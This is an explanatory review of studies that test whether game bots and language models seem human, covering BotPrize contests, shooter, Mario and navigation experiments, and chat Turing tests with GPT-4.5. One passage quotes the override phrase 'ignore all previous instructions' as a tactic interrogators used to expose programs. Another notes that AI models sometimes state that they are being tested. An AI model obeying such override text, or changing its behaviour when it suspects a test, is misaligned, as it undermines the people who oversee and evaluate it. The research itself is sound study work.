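The votes alone cannot establish Miikkulainen's claim to UT Austin News that reaching 50% was "not a fluke". If the votes are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for MirrorBot's 52.2%, based on 23 votes, runs from about 33% to 71%, and the interval for UT^2 runs from about 34% to 69%. If one "human" vote had gone the other way, MirrorBot would have scored 47.8% (11 of 23) and UT^2 48.1% (13 of 27), and each would have missed the prize. A bot that judges call human 40% of the time in the long run would still get at least 12 "human" votes out of 23 in about one contest in six.

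The real uncertainty is larger because the votes were not independent. The same four people cast all of them over several matches, and a judge who likes one style of play will probably vote for it again. Four other judges might have given quite different scores.

There is better evidence that the two winners were more convincing than the other bots. They received 26 "human" votes out of 50, while the other four bots together received 24 out of 96. UT^2 had already won the warm-up contest, where it also scored higher than half of the human players. MirrorBot won the next BotPrize, in 2014, after the organizers added ratings from spectators. TechRaptor reports that it finished three percentage points below the top human.

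The comparison with humans is much less certain. Together the winning bots scored 52% and the humans 41.4%, a lead of about 11 points. The 95% interval for this difference runs from about 7 points behind the humans to 29 points ahead, and allowing for the small number of judges would widen it. The 2012 votes are therefore compatible with the winning bots being somewhat less convincing than the average human player, equally convincing or much more convincing.

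### Fifty percent and "more human than human"

A fixed pass mark of 50% does not depend on how the humans in the same game scored, so passing it does not make a bot indistinguishable from them. In 2012, a bot that scored 41% would have matched the average human but won nothing, and two of the four humans would have failed the test.

TechRaptor describes using the median score of the human judges as the pass mark, which avoids this problem. The median in 2012 was 41.5%, so MirrorBot and UT^2 would also have passed under that rule. But with only four humans, the pass mark depends heavily on who played.

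New Atlas headlined its report "More human than human", and HuffPost UK's *BotPrize 2012* (2012) used the same phrase. Both winners scored above the average human, but one human scored above both bots, another tied with MirrorBot, and the bots as a group scored below the humans. UT Austin News was more careful, reporting that UT^2 had seemed more human-like than half the humans it played against. That half consisted of two people, one of whom probably received only 13 votes.

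Gizmodo objected that the human players should have scored 100%, and concluded that the judges had utterly failed to recognize human traits. The judges did make many mistakes, but the 2012 players were also in an unusual situation, because they had to work out which of the others were bots while they played. The 2008 confederates, who only had to fight, received the top rating in 68% of cases. Before the 2012 final, Schrum and colleagues had noted in their slides that humans were "not very human either" and asked whether judging changed the game.

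MirrorBot responded to a friendly movement within a fraction of a second, while a human watching another player might not have responded at all. This difference helps explain how a bot could score above a person without playing more like a human.

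## Tests that hide the judging from the players

Having to judge one another may have changed how the humans played in the 2012 BotPrize. Even and colleagues ran three experiments with *Unreal Tournament 2004* to find a way for players to judge without changing how they play.

*Immersion level and bot player identification in a multiplayer online game* (Łupkowski and Krajewska, 2018) traces the idea of a judge who doesn't know about the test to Michael Mauldin. He put a chat program into the text-based multiplayer game TinyMud and described the results in 1994. The players assumed that everyone else was a person, so they gave the program the benefit of the doubt until it made a serious mistake. Mauldin called this an "unsuspecting" Turing test.

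### A questionnaire with decoy questions

In their first experiment, Even and colleagues tried to hide the question about the opponent among other questions. They recruited sixteen engineering students and told them only that the experiment was about video games and that each match would have a different "configuration". Each student played eight one-on-one matches, five against bots and three against other students.

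After every match, the students answered four questions about the map, three about the music, one about the length of the match and two about the opponent. For the last two, they had to say whether a human or a computer program had controlled the opponent and rate their certainty on a ten-step scale. The researchers left out an "I don't know" option because people may choose it to avoid thinking about the answer.

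The disguise failed. When the researchers asked at the end what the experiment had been for, eleven of the sixteen students mentioned evaluating the opponents or bots. Five said they had changed the way they played. (The article gives these as 61% and 28%, which would fit 18 people, not 16.)

Even and colleagues suspected that engineering students pay unusual attention to the software behind a game. The students also had to say after every match whether their opponent was human, which probably revealed the purpose of the test.

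The eleven correct guesses may overstate the problem, because some students may have worked out the purpose only when asked about it, too late to change how they played. The researchers asked students in which round they had understood the purpose, but did not report the answers. The five students who changed their play are more direct evidence that the test affected the game. That number is too small to estimate their share precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 59%. Guessing the purpose of a test can also affect results for AI models, some of which generate text during tests stating that they are being tested.

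### Sixty AI researchers as judges

In the second experiment, the researchers did not hide the judging, and they studied the judges themselves. They held a contest at the conference of the French Association for Artificial Intelligence, with 60 members of the country's AI research community as judges. Each judge played one match against each of the three finalist bots and one against another judge. The researchers told them to identify each opponent but to play as they normally would.

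While preparing the contest, the researchers noticed that some bots became repetitive after three minutes, going back and forth, always taking the same path or repeating the same attack. Matches that ended after five kills lasted only about two and a half minutes on average, too short to reveal this weakness, so the researchers raised the limit to ten kills, with a maximum of five minutes.

A player's score rose when a judge called the player human and fell when a judge called it a bot. A negative score means more judges took the player for a bot than for a human. The last column of the table converts the scores into humanness scores, assuming that each verdict added or subtracted one point before averaging.

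| Player | Contest score | Humanness score (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Human players, average | 0.38 | 69% |
| A Human Guy (bot) | −0.19 | 41% |
| Communauté de Nao (bot) | −0.29 | 36% |
| AOP (bot) | −0.33 | 34% |

All three bots had negative scores, and the difference between humans and bots was statistically significant (p < 0.001). Discrimination was about 32 points, compared with 48 in the 2008 BotPrize and 7 in 2012, although the players, bots and rules differed each time. A player's humanness score had no significant link to winning the match or to the number of kills or self-inflicted deaths.

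### Do experienced players judge better?

Even and colleagues then compared the gaming habits of the ten most accurate judges, the ten least accurate and the 40 in between. The best judges identified all four opponents correctly, and the worst were wrong about at least three.

| Habit | Ten best judges | Ten worst judges | Statistical result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite types of game | Shooters, action and adventure games | Sports, racing, management and massively multiplayer online games | Significant (p = 0.024) |
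| How often they play | Typically every day | Typically never | Not significant (p = 0.3) |
| Have played against bots | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 | No significance test reported |
| Have played with strangers online | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | No significance test reported |
| Have played with people in the same room | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 | No significance test reported |

It makes sense that people who play shooters would be better at judging the opponents in them. Some of the novices were surprised when an opponent started jumping with nothing to jump over. Regular players know that people do this to make themselves harder to hit in the head.

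But four matches per judge are too few to distinguish skill from luck. If all 60 judges had been equally skilled, with the accuracy that the contest scores imply, chance alone would have produced about 11 judges with no mistakes and about eight with three or more. That is close to the ten of each that the researchers compared. The link with favorite games suggests that skill played some part, but the test spread a small number of judges over many types of game, so the link needs confirmation with more matches per judge.

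Łupkowski and Krajewska had 15 experienced and 15 casual players each fight a battle in the online game *World of Warships* against a team of either all humans or all bots. Afterwards, the players filled in a questionnaire about how absorbed they had been, which also asked what kind of opponents they had faced. Eleven of the experienced players answered that question correctly. Eight of the casual players did so according to the paper's table, but only seven according to its text. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.534).

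Experienced and casual players made different mistakes. All seven experienced players who faced humans recognized them as human, but four of the eight who faced bots thought they were human too. This fits Mauldin's idea that players give others the benefit of the doubt. The casual players more often made the opposite mistake, taking humans for bots in five of eight cases.

Many of the experienced players thought humans play chaotically, so they suspected bots when the other team seemed well organized. Other participants took chaotic play as a sign of bots. The experienced players were also more confident, and were often surprised to learn they had been wrong.

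### Reporting suspicious opponents

In their third experiment, Even and colleagues gave *Unreal Tournament 2004* players a form for reporting opponents, instead of asking them to judge anyone during the game. Many online games have a similar form for reporting cheating or other bad behavior. The researchers reasoned that the least believable bots would attract the most reports.

The researchers recruited 17 people through advertisements around the city and told them the experiment was about reporting forms. They also said that some participants might be able to cheat, although nobody could. The players had to score as many points as they could in four five-minute matches and report anything suspicious. The form offered seven reasons for a report, including automatic aiming, increased resistance to damage and using a bot.

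Seven participants, the control group, played only against other people. The other ten each played against one human and two bots, A Human Guy and AOP, which had come first and third in the contest. The group with bots averaged 2.7 reports per person and the control group averaged one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

In the group with bots, 85.2% of the reports were about a bot. Random reporting would have given about 67%, because two of every three opponents were bots. The published numbers fit 23 reports about bots and four about humans. The researchers conclude that bots drew five times as many reports as humans, but players faced twice as many bots, so the ratio per opponent was about three to one.

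The players did not seem to realize how many bots they had met. Those who had faced two bots guessed 0.6 on average, and the control group, which had faced none, guessed 0.71, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.869). So the players often noticed something odd about the bots but did not conclude that a machine was in control.

The reasons they gave help explain this. The most common were increased resistance to damage, automatic aiming and using a bot. Of the reports about A Human Guy, four were for automatic aiming, and three each for using a bot, resisting damage and altering the walls to see through them. A player who reports someone for automatic aiming may well believe a human is cheating. The cover story made this interpretation more likely by telling players to expect cheats among the other participants.

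Player reports measure suspicion of unfair play, which only partly overlaps with doubt about whether a player is human. For example, a very skilled person might be reported many times, while a bot that wanders harmlessly might never be reported.

Players' reports of cheating in commercial games can also be very inaccurate. According to PC Gamer's *Over 60 percent of Call of Duty players reported for cheating*, most of the players reported in Call of Duty play on consoles, although nearly all the cheaters play on PCs. Many of the mistaken reports came from players who did not know their opponent had a legitimate source of information, such as a spy camera.

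Even and colleagues found that players who made more reports also rated the bots as less believable, with a correlation of −0.69 in the group that met bots (p = 0.027). They took this as support for their method. But the correlation was −0.74 (p = 0.058) in the control group, which met no bots. Suspicious people may simply make more reports and give lower ratings. The researchers acknowledged that they should have asked for a separate rating of each opponent.

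### The contest winner draws more reports

A Human Guy had won the contest, but the ranking of the two bots reversed in ordinary play. Players in the third experiment reported A Human Guy an average of 1.4 times each and AOP 0.7 times.

This result did not surprise Even and colleagues. A Human Guy copied other players' movements, as MirrorBot had done in 2012, so judges in the contest could mistake it for another judge or for someone trying to communicate. AOP's makers had designed it to play the game normally, so it relied less on the judging to seem human.

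If this explanation is right, a contest can reward a bot for a skill that is useful only in the contest.

However, the evidence for the reversal is weak, because neither the reports nor the contest clearly separated the two bots. The difference in reports was not significant (p = 0.202) and could easily be due to chance. In the contest, A Human Guy's humanness score was about 7 points higher than AOP's, but with about 60 verdicts on each bot, the 95% interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +24 points.

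Even a real reversal could have other causes, because the two experiments differed in more than the judging:

- The contest asked whether a player was human, while the reporting form asked about suspicious behavior. A Human Guy may have aimed in a way that looked like cheating without seeming less human overall.
- The contest judges were AI researchers. The participants in the third experiment came from the general public, and nearly half of them played video games every day.
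- Contest matches were duels of at most five minutes. In the third experiment, each player faced the same bots for up to twenty minutes, which gave them more time to notice repetition.

A larger study would need to show that judging itself changes which bot seems more human. Researchers could randomly assign players to a version of the game with open judging or to an ordinary version, keeping the bots, maps and match lengths the same. After the last match, they would ask both groups which opponents had been bots. If Even and colleagues' explanation is right, A Human Guy should do better than AOP with open judging and worse without it.

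Such a study could also include a copy of A Human Guy with the mirroring switched off. If mirroring explains the reversal, removing it should lower the bot's humanness score when people are judging openly and make much less difference in ordinary play.

The number of players needed depends on which difference the researchers want to confirm. About 30 players would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference in reports as large as the one in the third experiment, assuming the reports on the two bots vary independently. Confirming a 7-point difference in humanness scores would take roughly 740 verdicts on each bot, about twelve times as many as the contest collected.

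### Asking only after the match

Researchers can collect more verdicts by running a hidden test in a public online game. Pfau, Smeddinck and colleagues (2020) did this in *Bot or not?* to see whether bots could replace players who lose their connection. They released a fighting game for up to four players and revealed only after the matches that it was part of a study. Altogether, 312 players answered questions about which of the others had been bots.

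At a random point in a match, the researchers moved one player into a copy of the match where bots had replaced the opponents. A bot took that player's place in the original match. Each bot normally used a neural network trained on the moves of the person it replaced. If that person had not played long enough to train the network, a simpler bot that acted at random took over.

Pfau (2021), in *Deep Player Behavior Modeling*, reports how often players called each kind of opponent human.

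| Opponent | "Human" verdicts / all verdicts | Humanness score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68 / 78 | 87% |
| Bot trained on the replaced player | 53 / 62 | 85% |
| Simple random bot | 75 / 229 | 33% |

Discrimination was about 54 points for the simple bots, so the players were paying enough attention to recognize crude behavior. For the trained bots it was less than 2 points, which was not significant. If the verdicts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the trained bots runs from about −10 to 13 points, so the result does not prove that they were indistinguishable from people.

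The timing of the replacements also favored the trained bots. A trained bot could take over only after the real person had played for a while, so players may have called it human partly because of what they had seen that person do. The simple bots took over when there was too little play to learn from, usually earlier in the match, so players saw less of the human and more of the bot. Asking players separately about the play before and after each replacement would show how much this helped the trained bots.

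## Judging from recordings: Quake, Super Mario, a simulated town and chat transcripts

Researchers can also record a game and have other people judge afterwards which players were human. The players then have no reason to change how they play, and the judges don't have to fight while they judge. Togelius and colleagues therefore expected watchers to judge more accurately than players.

### Quake players on videotape

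In *Creating Human-like Synthetic Characters with Multiple Skill Levels*, Laird and Duchi used recordings for their 2001 test with the shooter *Quake II*. They had learned from earlier work on military simulations that participants judge poorly, partly because participants see another character only when it comes into view and have to guess what it knows. They therefore recorded each match from the candidate's point of view.

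They made 11 versions of a bot by changing one setting of a reference version at a time. The settings were how long the bot took to make a decision, how well it aimed, how many tactics it had and how aggressive it was. Each version fought the same human expert for three minutes, and so did five people, two of whom had never played this type of game. Eight judges then watched the tapes. They knew that some players were bots, but not which ones.

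The judges voted "human" 16 times out of 18 for the human players and 21 times out of 48 for the bots, so the humanness scores are 89% and 44%, and discrimination is 45 points. This is close to the 48 points of the 2008 BotPrize, where the judges played, but the bots and the game were different. Only the judge with the most experience of *Quake II* made no mistakes.

The judges also rated each player's skill and humanness from 1 to 10. All five humans averaged higher for humanness (6.8 to 8.3) than any bot (6.7 at most). The bot's decision time clearly affected its ratings.

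| Time per decision | Bot's kills for each kill by the expert | Skill rating | Humanness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 0 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 0.25 seconds | 0.23 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 0.1 seconds | 0.63 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 0.05 seconds | 0.71 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| As fast as possible (about 0.025 seconds) | 0.93 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

The bot seemed most human when it took a tenth of a second to make each decision, which was Laird and Duchi's best estimate of human speed. Slower bots kept running into walls, and faster ones won more fights but seemed less human.

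Aim had a similar effect. The version with the best aim used more exact information than a person has to calculate where a moving target would be when the shot arrived, and it got a humanness rating of 5.0. Both versions with weaker aim got 6.7, although the weakest never killed the expert. A game maker could therefore make this bot easier to beat by weakening its aim, without making it seem less human. Bots with more tactics also got higher humanness ratings, but the judges disagreed widely. Aggressiveness made no notable difference, although some of the 2008 BotPrize judges later took it as a sign of a human.

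Laird and Duchi called this a pilot study, and each rating came from only a few votes. Every judge who saw the bot with a decision time of 0.1 seconds took it for a human, but the most experienced judge never saw it. The number of votes is also unclear. According to the paper, three judges watched each tape, which would give 48 votes for 16 players, but it reports 66.

### A score weighted by experience

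*Believability Testing and Bayesian Imitation in Interactive Computer Games* (Gorman, Thurau and colleagues, 2006) proposed a standard score for comparing bots. The score was meant to reflect how sure each judge was and how much the judge knew about shooters.

The researchers tested the believability of bots that imitated people playing *Quake II*. Their program learned from recordings which items a player went for when carrying particular weapons and supplies, and how the player moved, jumped and shot on the way. The researchers compared these bots with human players and with Gladiator, a well-regarded bot that followed hand-written rules.

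Judges took an online survey with 15 groups of three clips, each about 20 seconds long and filmed from the character's viewpoint. The clips in a group showed similar behavior so that judges could compare them. Judges rated each clip from 1 ("human") to 5 ("artificial"), with 3 for "don't know". They also rated their own experience with shooters from 1 (never played) to 5 (played daily). Twenty people finished the survey, which produced 900 ratings.

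The believability index for one kind of player is:

*b* = (1 / *nm*) × Σ (*e* / *ē*) × (5 − *r*) / 4

Here *n* is the number of judges, *m* the number of clips of that kind, *r* a judge's rating of a clip, *e* that judge's experience and *ē* the judges' average experience. The sum covers every judge and clip. The last fraction converts a rating of "human" to 1, "artificial" to 0 and "don't know" to 0.5. The fraction before it gives more weight to experienced judges.

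Suppose a daily player (*e* = 5) and a novice who has never played (*e* = 1) watch one clip. Their average experience is 3. If the daily player answers "human" and the novice answers "artificial", the index is (5/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) / 2, or 0.83. If they swap answers, the index falls to 0.17. An unweighted average would be 0.5 in both cases.

The human players and the imitation bots both scored 0.69, and Gladiator scored 0.36. The weighting hardly changed the results. Without it, judges classified 68% of the human players' clips, 69% of the imitation bots' clips and 37% of Gladiator's clips as human. Discrimination was therefore about 31 points for Gladiator and roughly zero for the imitation bots.

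More experienced judges recognized humans more often and mistook Gladiator, a rule-based bot, for a human less often, but they were also more likely to take the imitation bots for humans. One daily player wrote that a character fired its gun for no reason, "so must be human". Others mentioned unnecessary jumping. The imitation bots had copied these habits from real people, so the same knowledge of how people play that helped the judges spot Gladiator made them easier to fool. An index that gives experienced judges more weight also gives this mistake more weight.

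The test left out combat, which the imitation bots had not learned. One judge pointed out that this gave people fewer chances to notice anything artificial.

### Super Mario at a games show

Togelius and colleagues ran a larger test with spectators in December 2010, at the Asia Game Show in Hong Kong. They showed 60 people 20- to 30-second clips of Mario playing a short level. After each clip, the spectators voted on whether a human or a computer had controlled Mario, or chose "not decided". The organizers varied the order of the clips and showed each player at least twice.

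The five bots came from a contest that rewarded playing well and from the organizers' own experiments, so nobody had designed them to seem human. The human was a fairly skilled player who went through the level without exploring.

| Player | "Human" votes | "Computer" votes | Not decided | Humanness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human player | 22 | 32 | 6 | 37% |
| REALM bot | 17 | 30 | 13 | 28% |
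| Erek Speed's bot | 9 | 41 | 10 | 15% |
| Robin Baumgarten's bot | 6 | 46 | 8 | 10% |
| Forward Agent | 6 | 48 | 6 | 10% |
| Forward Jumping Agent | 0 | 54 | 6 | 0% |

(The text of the chapter gives the REALM bot 20 "computer" votes, but only the table's figure of 30 brings its total to 60.)

More than half of the spectators thought the human player was a computer. The human still ranked first, but by only five votes over the REALM bot. If the votes are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between their humanness scores is about −8 to 25 points. The bots scored 13% on average, which gives a discrimination of 24 points. Much of that comes from bots that were easy to recognize, such as one that jumped constantly as it ran.

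The REALM bot explored more than the others. It moved in both directions, picked up items, attacked or avoided enemies, and started its jumps before reaching the edge of a gap. Togelius and colleagues suggest that the human player's skill may have made him look less human, since a simple program also runs steadily forward and jumps when necessary.

They concluded that watching is a suitable way to assess believability. But the test could not compare judges who watched with judges who played, because only one person at a time can play this version of *Super Mario Bros*. The human baseline was also a single clip of one man. Another player, or the same man exploring more, might have scored very differently.

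### Comparing clips in pairs

*The Turing Test Track of the 2012 Mario AI Championship*, by Shaker, Togelius and colleagues, describes the next edition, for which the organizers changed the question. Seventy-three people each watched two pairs of videos online, each video about a minute long, and said which player in each pair was more human-like, instead of judging players one at a time. They could also answer "both equally" or "none of them". This time the players were two humans, a novice and an expert, and three bots entered in a contest for human-like play.

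| Player | Times shown | Times chosen | Share chosen | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice human | 45 | 27 | 60% | 31.0% |
| VLS bot | 68 | 34 | 50% | 25.8% |
| Expert human | 60 | 27 | 45% | 23.2% |
| TomAgent | 54 | 16 | 30% | 15.3% |
| WSU-Mario-CAT | 65 | 6 | 9% | 4.8% |

For the official score, the organizers divided each player's share by the sum of all five shares, which makes the average score 20%. The winning bot scored above average, at 25.8%. This is not the percentage of judges who took the bot for a human, because no judge answered that question. Judges chose neither video in about a quarter of the 146 comparisons, which lowered the shares of some or all of the players.

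The VLS bot scored higher than the expert human, but judges' choices for the bot did not differ significantly from their choices for either human. To tune the bot, its makers had asked thirty testers to watch it and a person play, then say which was better at collecting coins, crossing gaps and several other tasks. The makers then adjusted the bot's settings to remove the differences.

WSU-Mario-CAT learned mainly to finish levels and was the least convincing bot. It ran to the right and often ducked when there was nothing to duck under. Shaker and colleagues noticed that the humans sometimes stood still, as if thinking, which the bots rarely did. They concluded that experts are easier to imitate than beginners. This conclusion is tentative because they had only one expert and one beginner, but it agrees with the votes on the skilled player in 2010.

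### BotPrize 2014: players and spectators judge the same contestants

The 2014 BotPrize allows a more direct comparison of playing and watching, because players and spectators judged the same ten contestants. Players voted inside *Unreal Tournament 2004* during sessions in June, and spectators judged through an online crowdsourcing platform between July 7 and August 18, according to the dates announced in *BotPrize 2014 Competition* (Peralta Donate, Bedia and colleagues, 2014). *Optimising Humanness* (Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva) explains that the final score was the average of the two results. *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots* (Polceanu, Mora and colleagues) gives the full figures.

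| Player | Human or bot | Score from players | Score from spectators | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xenija | Human | 17.1% | 82.4% | 49.7% |
| MirrorBot | Bot | 20.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Player | Human | 19.3% | 63.2% | 41.2% |
| tmchojo | Human | 17.8% | 64.7% | 41.2% |
| NizorBot | Bot | 11.8% | 70.6% | 41.2% |
| BotTracker | Bot | 20.1% | 59.1% | 39.6% |
| CCBot | Bot | 6.2% | 70.6% | 38.4% |
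| Juan CVC | Human | 12.4% | 61.9% | 37.1% |
| OvGUBot | Bot | 10.5% | 60.9% | 35.7% |
| ADANN | Bot | 8.4% | 47.6% | 28.0% |

Spectators were far more willing than playing judges to call a player human, whether the player was a human or a bot. Humans averaged 16.6% with the playing judges and 68.0% with the spectators, while bots averaged 12.8% and 63.6%. The gap between humans and bots was about 4 points for both judges and spectators, so watching gave no visible advantage in telling them apart.

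Neither the players nor the spectators did well enough to support a firm conclusion. The spectators' percentages are consistent with only about 15 to 23 votes per contestant, so the 95% interval for their discrimination runs from roughly −9 to 19 points. The two groups also ranked the contestants differently. The players ranked BotTracker second and CCBot last, while the spectators ranked BotTracker ninth and CCBot tied for third.

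On one map, which had low gravity, even the humans looked like bots. They spent most of their time gliding through the air, so their movement was easy to predict and there was little else to judge. Polceanu and colleagues concluded that a contest should compare bots with humans in the same conditions instead of setting a pass mark of 50%, which none of the four humans reached in 2014.

Mora and colleagues later retested the top two bots using only spectators as judges, asking 61 people to watch seven 20-second videos of fights. NizorBot received 57 "human" votes out of a possible 122 and MirrorBot received 47, the reverse of their order in 2014. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but a short video of a fight also gives MirrorBot little opportunity to mirror anyone. Mora and colleagues do not report how often people recognized the humans in the videos, so we can't tell from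 the scores how well the spectators could judge.

### How the form of the answer changes the result

The 2014 spectators and players saw a similar difference between humans and bots, but their percentages of "human" answers were very different. Answers to a yes-or-no question depend on how convinced a judge must be before saying "human", which varies between people. Other answer formats depend on this less.

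The same impressions can produce different scores, depending on the question and how strict the judge is. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that player A is human and a 55% chance that player B is. On a yes-or-no question, the judge says both are human, and each scores 100%. A stricter judge with the same impressions might say both are bots, and each would score 0%. On a ten-point scale, the two players get nearly the same rating. If the judge has to pick the more human-like player, A scores 100% and B scores 0%.

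Togelius and colleagues used yes-or-no questions in 2010 partly because they were simple to run at an unfamiliar venue. They also favored yes-or-no questions and comparisons over rating scales because people interpret scales differently. With comparisons, judges don't have to decide how humanlike behavior must be to earn a "yes", but a slight preference shared by many judges can produce a large lead.

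In *Studying Believability Assessment in Racing Games*, Pacheco, Tokarchuk and Perez-Liebana (2018) varied the method of judging rather than the bots, for example by asking for rankings instead of yes-or-no answers. Judges watched recordings from two racing games. The changes affected the scores of both humans and bots, and the researchers concluded that believability depends partly on the questionnaire's design, as well as on the game and its genre.

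All these forms collect one verdict on a whole clip, so they don't show when a player did something odd. In *Discrete versus Ordinal Time-Continuous Believability Assessment* (2021), Pacheco, Melhart and colleagues had participants play a one-minute game in which a computer-controlled character chased them through a maze. Participants then watched a replay and continuously marked whether the character was acting as a human would in that situation. They did this for two characters that behaved differently, then chose the more believable one.

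Some participants marked each moment "yes" or "no", while others moved a line up or down as far as they liked. The researchers divided the replays into three-second pieces and counted how often each character's believability was above its own average. In the yes-or-no group, the difference between the two characters' counts correlated well with the final choice (0.74). In the line group, the correlation was −0.11, so the markings did not predict the choice.

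This does not establish that yes-or-no marking is more accurate. The researchers checked it against another simple choice, which may have favored the simpler tool. Both characters were programs, so nobody knows which was really more believable. Only 27 of the 89 people who tried the game gave usable results, 16 with yes-or-no marking and 11 with the line. The correlation also weakened when the researchers ignored moments close to the average.

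Continuous marks can still help explain a verdict by linking it to particular behavior, and they can also help people build bots. In her thesis, *Believability Assessment and Modelling in Video Games*, Pacheco trained a model to predict people's marks from what was happening in the game. She then used its predictions to influence an agent's behavior, which made the agent more believable overall.

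### Ranking the residents of a simulated town

With language models, researchers could test the believability of characters that talk, remember and make plans. *Generative Agents* (2023), by Park, O'Brien and colleagues, described a small simulated town with 25 residents, all run by a language model. The program kept a written record of what each resident observed and wrote plans for the resident's day. From time to time, it also drew general conclusions from the record, which the researchers called reflections.

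The researchers tested the residents by interviewing them after two simulated days. They asked each resident to describe itself, recall people and events, state its plans, react to surprises such as a burning breakfast, and draw on what it had learned about others. They then had the residents answer the same questions again with parts of the system switched off. For a human comparison, they hired an online worker for each resident to watch a replay of its life, read its record and answer in its voice.

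One hundred raters each watched a replay of one resident's life and could read its record. They ranked the five sets of answers from most to least believable. The researchers turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a method for rating players in online games from their wins and losses.

| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.9 |
| Without reflections | 26.9 |
| Without reflections or plans | 25.6 |
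| Human worker playing the resident | 23.0 |
| Without observations, reflections or plans | 21.2 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the human workers and the version with no record at all. The ranking suggests that each part of the system helped. All the versions answered questions about the same two days, which the full system had produced, so the test did not show how the weaker versions would have behaved in the town.

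The raters judged how believable the answers were for a character they knew to be simulated. The full system's lead over the workers is therefore a result about character believability, and does not mean that the raters took the system for a human. The workers had to learn someone else's life from a replay, whereas the program could search the whole record. Park and colleagues described the workers as a basic standard of human performance, not the best that people could do.

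The raters could check some answers against the record, but a believable answer may still be wrong. Park and other colleagues used a stricter standard in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 real people and had a language model answer survey questions as each of them. The model's answers matched the participants' answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. This measures how accurately the model reproduces a particular person's answers, whether or not anyone finds the character convincing.

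Researchers still judge game characters by simple ratings of short clips, as in *Breaking Players' expectations* (2025). They also use language models as judges, which makes it easy to collect many ratings, but the models may not judge as people do.

### Chatting with a person and a program at once

In most chat tests, the judge takes part and can choose the questions. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students and 158 online workers and randomly assigned each to ask questions or answer them. Each interrogator chatted with a person and a program at the same time, on a split screen that resembled an ordinary messaging app. The interrogator had to decide which was the person, say how sure they were, and give a reason.

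The split screen lets the interrogator compare the program with a real person, and the forced choice removes the problem of deciding how humanlike something must seem to be judged human. The programs delayed each message by a time that depended on message length, because an instant reply would have revealed that they were programs.

GPT-4.5 won 73% of its 254 games, with 69% against the students and 76% against the online workers. A second language model, LLaMa-3.1, won 56% overall. Both had instructions to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five sets of instructions on seven models. With only a basic instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% of its games and LLaMa-3.1 won 38%.

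The interrogators most often cited style, such as a typing mistake, and next most often how the conversation flowed. Their reasons had little to do with intelligence. Bergen explained in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making mistakes as a person would. Many makers of shooter bots had likewise found that a missed shot could make a player seem human.

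The study appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, along with a replication that used 15-minute conversations. UC San Diego reports that models also passed as human in these longer conversations, but does not give their scores. Nearly 500 people took part across all the experiments. GPT-4.5 dates from early 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

### Reading a conversation instead of having it

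In *GPT-4 Is Judged More Human than Humans in Displaced and Inverted Turing Tests* (2024), Rathi, Taylor and colleagues gave people transcripts from an earlier test, in which each interrogator had talked to either a person or a program. The transcripts left out only the timing of the messages, and the readers had time to go back and compare answers. The readers were still less accurate than the live interrogators had been, and did worse than guessing overall. They called the best version of GPT-4 human more often than they called real people human.

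The obvious explanation is that readers, like people watching a recorded game, can't follow up on anything that seems odd. Warwick and Shah also stress active questioning in their study of transcripts from Turing tests at the Royal Society in London in 2014.

But most interrogators make little use of this advantage. In Jones and Bergen's experiments, 61% of the games involved small talk about daily life or personal details, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the other party would react, or tried to override the program's instructions with a message such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did either. A reader is probably at little disadvantage when the conversation was just small talk, and at a greater one when the interrogator was testing a suspicion that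 the reader does not share.

The direct comparisons therefore give little support to the idea that watchers judge better than participants. In the 2014 BotPrize, players and spectators were about equally bad at telling humans from bots. In the 2026 revival, judges who played did much better than those who watched, and live interrogators did better than people who read chat transcripts. In all of these comparisons, the judges were different people and often had different amounts of time, which could also explain the results.

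A fairer test would draw players and watchers at random from the same group and give them the same matches. It could also record whether the players had set any traps, as Wiese did in 2008. If watchers did as well as players except in matches with traps, the players' advantage would come from being able to test a suspicion. If watchers did worse in all the matches, something else about being in the game must help, such as noticing how an opponent responds to one's own moves.

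## Navigation in a 3D game: human judges and programs that imitate them

In a shooter, judges have to assess aiming, tactics and movement together. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues studied only navigation, using a modern team combat game with the combat removed. The character starts on an island, jumps across to the main map and runs to a target, which appears at random in one of 16 places.

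### Training an agent to move more like a person

Milani and colleagues started with two agents that Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) had built for *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*. Both were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. They earned reward for approaching and reaching the target, and lost some for dying and for every step. The "symbolic" agent received only a few numbers, such as its position and the distance to the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away things were.

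This reward encouraged the agents to arrive quickly but did not take into account how they moved. When Milani and colleagues watched recordings, they saw the agents swing the camera wildly, run into walls and sometimes move more slowly than expected. They trained a new version of the hybrid agent with a penalty for each of these faults. For example, it lost 0.05 points for hitting a wall and earned one point for reaching the target. They also let it turn by six different angles to each side instead of three, which reduced its smallest turn from 30 degrees to 18.

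All three agents learned to reach the target in about 12 seconds on average, so differences in skill probably don't explain why one looked more human than another. But the researchers made all the changes together, so the results don't show which mattered most.

### Six pairs of videos

The researchers recruited judges through an online crowdsourcing platform. Each judge watched six pairs of videos. In each pair, one video showed a person and the other showed an agent heading for the same target. The judge chose which of the two "navigates more like a human would in the real world", explained the choice and rated how certain they were.

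| Agent | Judges | Median accuracy | 95% interval | Median uncertainty (1 = extremely certain, 5 = extremely uncertain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 50 | 83% | 67–100% | 2.17 |
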